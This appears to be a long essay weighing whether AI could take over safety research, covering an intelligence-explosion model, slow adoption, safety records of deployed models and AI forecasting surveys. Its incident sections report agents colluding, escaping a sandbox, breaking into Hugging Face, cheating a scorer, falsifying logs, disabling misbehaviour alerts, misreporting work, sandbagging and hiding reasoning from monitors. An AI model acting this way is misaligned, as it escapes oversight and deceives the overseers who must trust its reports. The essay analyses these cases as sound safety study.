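Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency. It has improved a lot. Developers in 2026 need about 700 times less computing than in 2019 to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. Let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which new improvements arrive, and $C$ the capability of the AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1%. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed, progress speeds itself up when

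$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below one, so growth continues only because more and more people do research. The second term is the AI loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. This term is the product of the two steps' strengths, so the loop is weak if either step is.

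In a made-up example, the first term is 0.6. If 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability makes improvements arrive 0.6% faster, the loop adds 0.3. The sum is 0.9, so progress slows down. If 1% more capability made improvements arrive 1% faster instead, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

The sum has to be well away from one before it makes a dramatic difference. If it stays constant at $\mathcal{E}$, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $A^{\mathcal{E}-1}$, which gives these results:

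| Sum of the effects | Growth rate after efficiency improves tenfold | After it improves a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 times the original | 0.13 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 times | 0.5 times |
| 1.1 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1.3 | 2 times | 8 times |

At first, successors would hardly notice whether the sum was 0.9 or 1.1. At 1.3 they would have a serious problem, because each round of improvements would leave them less time to check the next.

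The sum won't stay constant in practice. It can fall if AI does most of the research but people still have to supply the judgement, or if researchers run short of chips or data. It also follows that automating all of AI research isn't enough for an explosion. If the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough, progress would slow down even with machines doing all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued otherwise in 1965, writing that a machine smarter than people would "unquestionably" set off an explosion because it could design better machines.

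Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4, and 15% to a factor of 4. The 9% comes from speedups AI engineers report, so it may be too high for the same reasons the polls may be. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

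Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the other estimate's increase from 9% to 15% is a factor of less than two. Both estimates use a small amount of public data, and they differ too much for either to be very reliable.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should produce a smaller speedup than the one before, and further gains need exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. METR's November report has weakened this last reason, because the acceleration shows up mostly in models that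 only Anthropic could see. The other reasons still stand, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support them with evidence that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models suddenly went from useless to extraordinary. He thinks both fields contain many easy improvements that a persistent enough AI can find. But testing whether an idea works in a large model may take an expensive training run, whereas checking a formal proof takes little computing power.

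The speed of progress also doesn't show how strong the self-improvement loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number similar to the one epidemiologists use to determine whether an infection spreads. If it is above one, each improvement leads to larger ones in the next generation of AI. The number can exceed one before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below one. A doubled pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a number above or below one.

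Leaving safety research to successors would work best if AI helped safety researchers a lot while the feedback loop of AI improving AI stayed weak. The worst case, which Cunningham and colleagues take seriously, is that AI gets much better at optimising AI systems but not at most other things. Successors would then face rapidly improving AI, and their tools would be poor at the less measurable parts of safety research.

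### Where the gains shrink outside the laboratories

AI companies have a strong incentive to use their own products well. In the rest of the economy, AI has increased activity much more than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

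Up to 2.8 times the coding produced about 1.3 times the releases, and users didn't obviously get more out of them. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. AI speeds up some of this, but much less than it speeds up writing code. After the release, people have to want the software, and they have no more time to use it than before. If the same relation held for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, it would yield about 1.7 times the finished work. This is close to METR's estimate, but public software and AI research are so different that the match may well be a coincidence.

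Companies have also found it hard to earn money from using AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. This is a crude measure, because a company counts the same whether AI added 1% to its earnings or 20%, and managers may not know how much of their earnings came from AI. Still, if agents were already doing most of the work in large companies, the share reporting an effect ought to have risen at least slightly.

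Most American firms don't use AI. The US Census Bureau, asking the same question each time, found that the share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm with one occasional user counts the same as a firm built around AI, so the share measures how many firms use AI, but not how much AI does in them.

Models also do less well on the tasks that would save the most time. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds at most of what its users ask, but less often at tasks that would take a human longer. Users presumably avoid many tasks they expect Claude to fail, so its success rate on a random sample of long tasks would probably be lower still.

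### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted a pattern like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and institutions can change, which usually takes decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

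Narayanan and Kapoor separate advances in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from adoption. Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they only replaced their steam engines with them. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Where mistakes are costly, as in medicine, people let a new system do more only as it proves reliable in practice, and faster computers don't shorten that process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge for a long time, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

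They don't exempt AI research. They point out that the number of papers in the field has grown exponentially, but it isn't clear the ideas have kept pace, since researchers tend to crowd around whatever is popular. An AI that multiplied the number of papers could make this worse. On their view, the delegation argument is wrong about Usefulness, at least for the near future, and its critics are wrong to expect dangerous agents before anyone can adapt.

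The strongest reply is that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it relies on AI, but an AI company can give a new model to its researchers the day it finishes training. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends considering how fast models improve separately from how fast they affect society. Its author thinks that many barriers to those effects will remain as AI gets better, but agrees that AI is already speeding up the improvement of models. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled, slow adoption elsewhere didn't prevent it. Extremely capable and dangerous AI could then exist while most firms were still deciding whether to pay for AI.

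This reply is convincing about capabilities research, but less so about safety research. Successors can run known tests and repair known failures inside the laboratory as fast as the models allow. But to deploy a new agent safely, they also need evidence of how agents behave over months of real use, agreement among people who have to understand that evidence, and sometimes a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor describe these slow steps. A company can skip them in capabilities research because a benchmark shows within hours whether a model has improved, but if it skips them in safety research, it may not discover a mistake until the agent is in use.

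## Safety records and incidents of deployed models

Companies have now used language models widely enough to have a record of how the models behave. This record is the most direct evidence on the Safety premise, but people draw opposite conclusions from it, partly because they have different kinds of safety in mind.

### How safe a research helper has to be

A language model is safe in ordinary use if it seldom does serious harm when people use it for everyday tasks. Its mistakes in these tasks are mostly small, and the user is usually present to notice them.

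A model is safe for supervised research if a laboratory can give it tools and a long task, and people or monitoring software can stop it before it does much damage. The model can meet this standard and still misbehave occasionally, as long as it does not stop the supervision from working.

A model doing research that nobody can fully check has to be honest and careful even where nobody would notice if it weren't. People will rely on its results when they decide whether to deploy a more capable agent.

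Models that are safe for supervised research are enough for someone who only plans to use AI help. Stopping safety work today would require models that people can trust to do research unchecked, because AI that did most of the field's work would produce far more than people could read. A chatbot's good behavior in conversation is weak evidence that it can be trusted with unchecked research.

### The favourable evidence

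The best-known incidents of 2026 happened in tests, in training or in companies' internal work, not in the conversations that hundreds of millions of people have with chatbots such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI also looks for misbehaviour that users may not report. It has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then check whether misbehaviour by the model might explain the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. The method is useful for finding problems, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the doubled rate could still be very low.

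Internal programming work is closer to research. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. Astra was flagged about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its instructions.

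Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment in each new model. In September 2026 it rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Two months earlier, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*, it had rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", which came out earlier that year. If Anthropic uses these words consistently, it thinks the risk is small but growing.

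Such ratings are based partly on comparisons with earlier models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the company had already judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying traits. This reasoning is sensible, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 too.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the older Claude Opus 4.6 argues that experience with previous models and the incentives in training gave little reason to expect a dangerous hidden goal. It adds that researchers find it hard to produce a coherently misaligned model even when they try. Tests before release found limited misalignment in particular contexts, but no dangerous hidden goal. Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined those tests, partly because it wasn't reliable enough on complex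 tasks.

Successors won't be able to rely on that last reason, because an AI that can do most of safety research has to be reliable on complex tasks. A safety argument that depends on the AI being unreliable stops holding at about the time the AI becomes useful. The ratings also measure risk, which depends on how much harm a model could do as well as how often it misbehaves. A model that often cheats in small ways could still get a low risk rating.

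### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

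METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many of the agents had already obtained answers by cheating. They were apparently looking for clues at Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked, because they expected it to read the record of their work and reject answers found the wrong way. METR concludes that this was a stronger motive than stealing answers, though OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

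Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and were inclined to help their peers. At least a fifth of the agents that METR studied also showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

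OpenAI didn't discover the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's supervision was therefore not enough to make these agents safe to use for research.

METR's investigation is a small example of the delegation that successors would depend on. The investigators had six days, and a single agent's record often ran to millions of tokens, which was too much for people to read in that time. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis and had to rely partly on work that nobody had checked. About 5% of the attacking agents were running on the same model. METR found that its AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. It noticed no lies from the analysts, but wasn't confident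 that it would have.

### Other incidents

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. It disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. If a tester tells a model to break into a practice network but has mistakenly left it connected to real ones, the model can do harm while trying to do what the tester asked. But a careful human expert would probably check whether the target was real, and successors would want the same care from an AI researcher.

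GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case, at least at first sight. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but gave up the launch because of problems found in internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what it was authorised to do without asking.

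Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the cause of the problem as the model becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before it had finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to make a model persist through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Researchers need that persistence, and Claude showed too little of it in the NeurIPS experiment. If developers fix this by rewarding persistence, they may get more of the behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. A model that misreports its own work would also be a poor researcher, even if it never attacked anything.

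OpenAI's supervision has improved since July, when the company took more than a week to notice an incident. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training and other work with tools for its most capable models.

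But supervision works only if agents don't tamper with it. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that flags misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts (Ghaffary 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was investigating whether its models tend to avoid monitoring more widely. The harm seems to have stayed inside the company. Still, for anyone who hopes to supervise AI agents that do research, this case is at least as worrying as the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were doing programming work rather than taking a hacking test.

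### Why it helps to read an AI's reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. Most of what METR learned about the agents' motives came from these texts. Agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer and that their actions were probably unauthorised. Investigators could have identified a break-in from the record of actions alone, but they would have had to guess the reason for it.

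Readable reasoning is especially useful when people can't judge a result directly. Suppose an AI doing research reports that a new agent passed a test for scheming. If its chain of thought contains a remark that the test is too easy but the reviewers won't notice, the reviewers can reject the result without understanding the test. Monitoring software can also read the reasoning during a task and stop an agent before it carries out a harmful plan it has written down.

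OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less dependable. Its *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack quotes the model's system card as describing "a substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour.

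These results mostly show what Astra can do when asked to hide things, so they aren't evidence that it does so without being asked. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model still has to write down its plans for harder ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because most research is hard. But a more capable model can do harder tasks without writing much, so the range of tasks that need little reasoning will probably grow.

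An agent's ability to underperform undetected is a particular problem for safety research. Supervisors can often see when an agent has attacked something, but they can't easily tell when it has deliberately missed a flaw in a safety test.

The decline also makes OpenAI's better alignment results harder to interpret. In a hypothetical case, both models misbehave on 2% of tasks, but the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. The monitor would then flag Sol on 1.6% of tasks and Astra on 0.8%, half as many, even though Astra misbehaves just as often. Astra did better in other OpenAI tests too, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But Mint reports that the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

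Researchers anticipated this weakness. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes its working through the same layers several times and so can do more thinking between written words. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less that this had made Astra harder to monitor than that other companies would take the design further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Without one, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could lose ground to a company that doesn't.

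### Correctable faults or a product of training

Optimists can read the incidents as faults in test design and training that companies now know how to fix. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the attack an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a lot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym were ones that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

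Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists further mitigating factors, though not as excuses: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, some guardrails were off, and OpenAI may have set up the test badly. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, blames OpenAI for judging the model's intent only once, at the start, instead of reassessing it as the agents gained new abilities.

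OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI is now training models to report when a task is broken and to ask for help or stop.

These fixes may not carry over to research. Safety researchers often work on problems that might have no solution, so an AI researcher would regularly face the same situation as an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task. Neither the AI nor its supervisors would know which problems were impossible. The supervisors would want it to keep trying for a long time, and then to admit failure honestly.

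Pessimists reply that reinforcement learning on hard tasks should be expected to produce such behaviour. Byrnes predicted this, arguing that it selects for success by any means. OpenAI's findings support part of this view. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and training then reinforced it. In one case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models cheat for reward in some way.

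In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly routine engineering. He had argued earlier, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve, because the training itself has to change and nobody knows how.

However, the agents don't fit Byrnes's picture of ruthlessness very well. Some agents volunteered for an experiment that would probably make them fail, in order to help the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do. They also wrote down what they were doing and why. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. This looks more like a mix of habits learned in training than the pursuit of one goal. Such a mix may be easier to correct,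 but it is also harder to predict.

The faults in the test explain why the July incident became so large, but not why agents carried on when they knew they were out of bounds. The evidence suggests that this behaviour came from training, so the pessimists seem right about its source. Whether developers can remove it depends on their finding the rewards that encourage cheating before their models do, and those rewards will be harder to find on harder tasks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after making alignment a priority for two months, which suggests that the problem isn't yet under control.

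Independent investigators haven't established how the behaviour arose in training. The scope METR agreed with OpenAI didn't cover that question, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether a company's remedies address the cause. No one has done such an investigation yet, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI itself.

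### How often models misbehave

We can't tell from these reports how common such behaviour is. Even for the attack on Hugging Face, the rate depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that were active on the message board at the time and had been there for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. The lower rate is a better guide to how often agents get into such a situation, while the higher rate is a better guide to how they behave in it.

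Companies also choose what to disclose. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports covering the previous six months. One involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient", according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI may have had only six incidents, or it may have chosen the six it found most instructive. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will appear less safe than one that does neither, so we can't rank companies by the number they report. METR admits that when it wrote its report, it also considered how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in.

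A better record would give the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. Suppose a model fails seriously with probability $p$ on each task, independently of the others, and people have thoroughly checked $n$ tasks without finding a failure. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this, at the usual 95% level, solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

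A model that completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure could still have a failure rate of 0.03%. If successors used it for a million similar tasks, they could have 300 serious failures. That might be acceptable in supervised research, where people would catch most of them, but even one could be unacceptable if it hid a flaw in the assessment of the next agent.

Even this calculation is impossible for research that nobody can fully check, because people can't count failures they can't recognise. Tests with hidden answers, like those suggested earlier, would give a usable failure rate only if the model behaved the same way when nobody knew the answer. The agents in July paid very close attention to how OpenAI would score them, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

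## What surveys and forecasts say about the future of language models

Experiments and incident records cover existing language models, but the delegation argument is about models nobody has built yet. Surveys and forecasts show what informed people expect of those models. Pollsters have asked thousands of people whether language models can reach human-level ability and, as a separate question, when AI of any kind will reach it. They have rarely asked whether AI could take over safety research.

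### Whether current methods are enough

The best-known survey on this is part of the AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 24 researchers on the panel gave reasons similar to Byrnes's. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that they thought current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past events.

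The question behind the 76% was only about scaling up, and it covered all current approaches, so the figure is not the share of AI researchers who think language models are a dead end, as people sometimes claim. A researcher could answer "unlikely" because they expect language models to reach AGI after one important addition, such as a better memory, or because they expect a new paradigm to replace them. Those two researchers would disagree about which kind of dangerous agent successors will face. The survey also predates nearly all the models whose research abilities anyone has tested since.

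In a smaller, more recent survey, held from 1 to 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be enough. Even if the sample were random, its margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so we can't tell whether most of the field thinks a breakthrough is needed. The survey also found that 22.3% thought AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists.

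Yann LeCun remains the most prominent sceptic about scaling language models, but the leading laboratories are investing on the assumption that it will work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves little time for anyone to invent a replacement for language models first. Laboratory staff can see unreleased models that most academics can't, but they also have a much larger financial stake in whether scaling works.

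Neither side's answer settles Usefulness. A language model might do most safety research without matching people at every other job. It might also match people at most jobs but be unable to form the concepts that safety research needs.

### When AI of any kind could match people

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that is on sale and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

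The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports tend to drop the assumption. If we multiply by its probability, the experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The panel was also predicting its own future opinion, and it might recognize AGI late if members argue about whether a system meets the definition.

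AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences and in a leading journal. It collected the answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. About 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents the leading laboratories, which now publish less.

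### How much depends on the definition

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. Taken literally, the two dates are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The previous round had the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

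Slow adoption shouldn't explain this gap, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked people to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps people think of a surgeon or a judge when they read "occupation" and of something smaller when they read "task", but Grace and her colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. A forecast that moves by half a century when the wording changes can't support precise calculations about a two-year window.

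A survey's forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. For example, suppose three researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 60%, 60% and zero. The median is 60%, which puts the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance before 2040, but the mean is 40%, which puts it after 2040.

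The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, gives much earlier dates, partly because it forecasts a narrower event. In its April 2025 scenario, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows by early 2028. By January 2026 the group had postponed its forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*.

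In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts earlier again. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, its members now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Eli Lifland, one of the members, had previously given a median of about 2030. Since such a system could also do the coding, the new forecast implies an automated coder by 2027 at the latest. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

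| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Its superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
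| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute means by AGI. The AI Futures Project thinks such AI may well arrive before 2028, whereas the Institute's median expert put the chance by 2039 at about 20%, after allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. The experts answered before METR's report came out, and some have probably changed their minds since. Still, the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

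Several other people with early dates also moved them because of METR's report. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, now thinks there is a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls a date that early an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, and notes that this community is small. Forecasts that respond to the same heavily redacted report are also not independent evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people who were surprised by the report should have moved their dates months earlier.

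In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticizes forecasts like the AI Futures Project's for extrapolating from tidy benchmark tasks. In OpenAI's data, the length of the real research tasks its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. This is a better measure than a benchmark if successors will depend on AI to do real research, but the data cover only a few months at one company.

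### Whether AI could take over safety research

None of these surveys reports when alignment researchers expect AI to take over their own field. The closest is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities about how AI might automate AI research, which milestones would come first, and what precautions would help. Many AI researchers consider such automation the field's most urgent risk, but they disagree about when it will happen and whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The interviews were also about AI research in general, and people have much more trouble telling good work from bad in alignment research.

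In AI Impacts' survey, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research. That counts against stopping the research, although it doesn't show who or what should do the extra work.

Forecasts of AI's impact are somewhat more relevant to Usefulness. In spring 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture or something even bigger. Yet when Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, the median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of just 2.5%. Most of these people evidently think AI can become far more capable without quickly transforming the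 economy. Research inside a laboratory might still change much faster than the economy, so we can't infer from either forecast how much help successors would get.

In a survey, alignment researchers could be asked separately when they expect AI to be able to run known tests, invent new ones, and judge whether an agent is safe. A single date for "automating alignment" would hide differences between these forecasts. For example, researchers who expect AI to run known tests by 2027 may think it will need decades to judge whether an agent is safe.

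### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have mostly underestimated how well AI would score on benchmarks. In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress. It adds that experts and superforecasters had earlier underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

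The programming result is less dramatic in absolute terms. A reader points out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, after the best earlier models had each solved one. But the same bias appears in another forecast. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

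The forecasts may turn out to be even further off in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems each carry a million-dollar prize, and the Riemann Hypothesis is one of them. If the proof credited to Claude and Levent Alpöge survives checking, it came 14 years before that date. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower and another quarter put it at 81% or higher, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

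Longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If a group's forecasts are unbiased, new evidence should push them later about as often as earlier. Together with the benchmark results, these shifts suggest that the median dates are too late. They don't prove a bias, because there are only three of them, one is only two years, and different people answered each survey.

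It is much harder to say by how many years. Experts who are badly wrong about benchmarks could still be roughly right about when AI will do whole jobs, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes jobs difficult.

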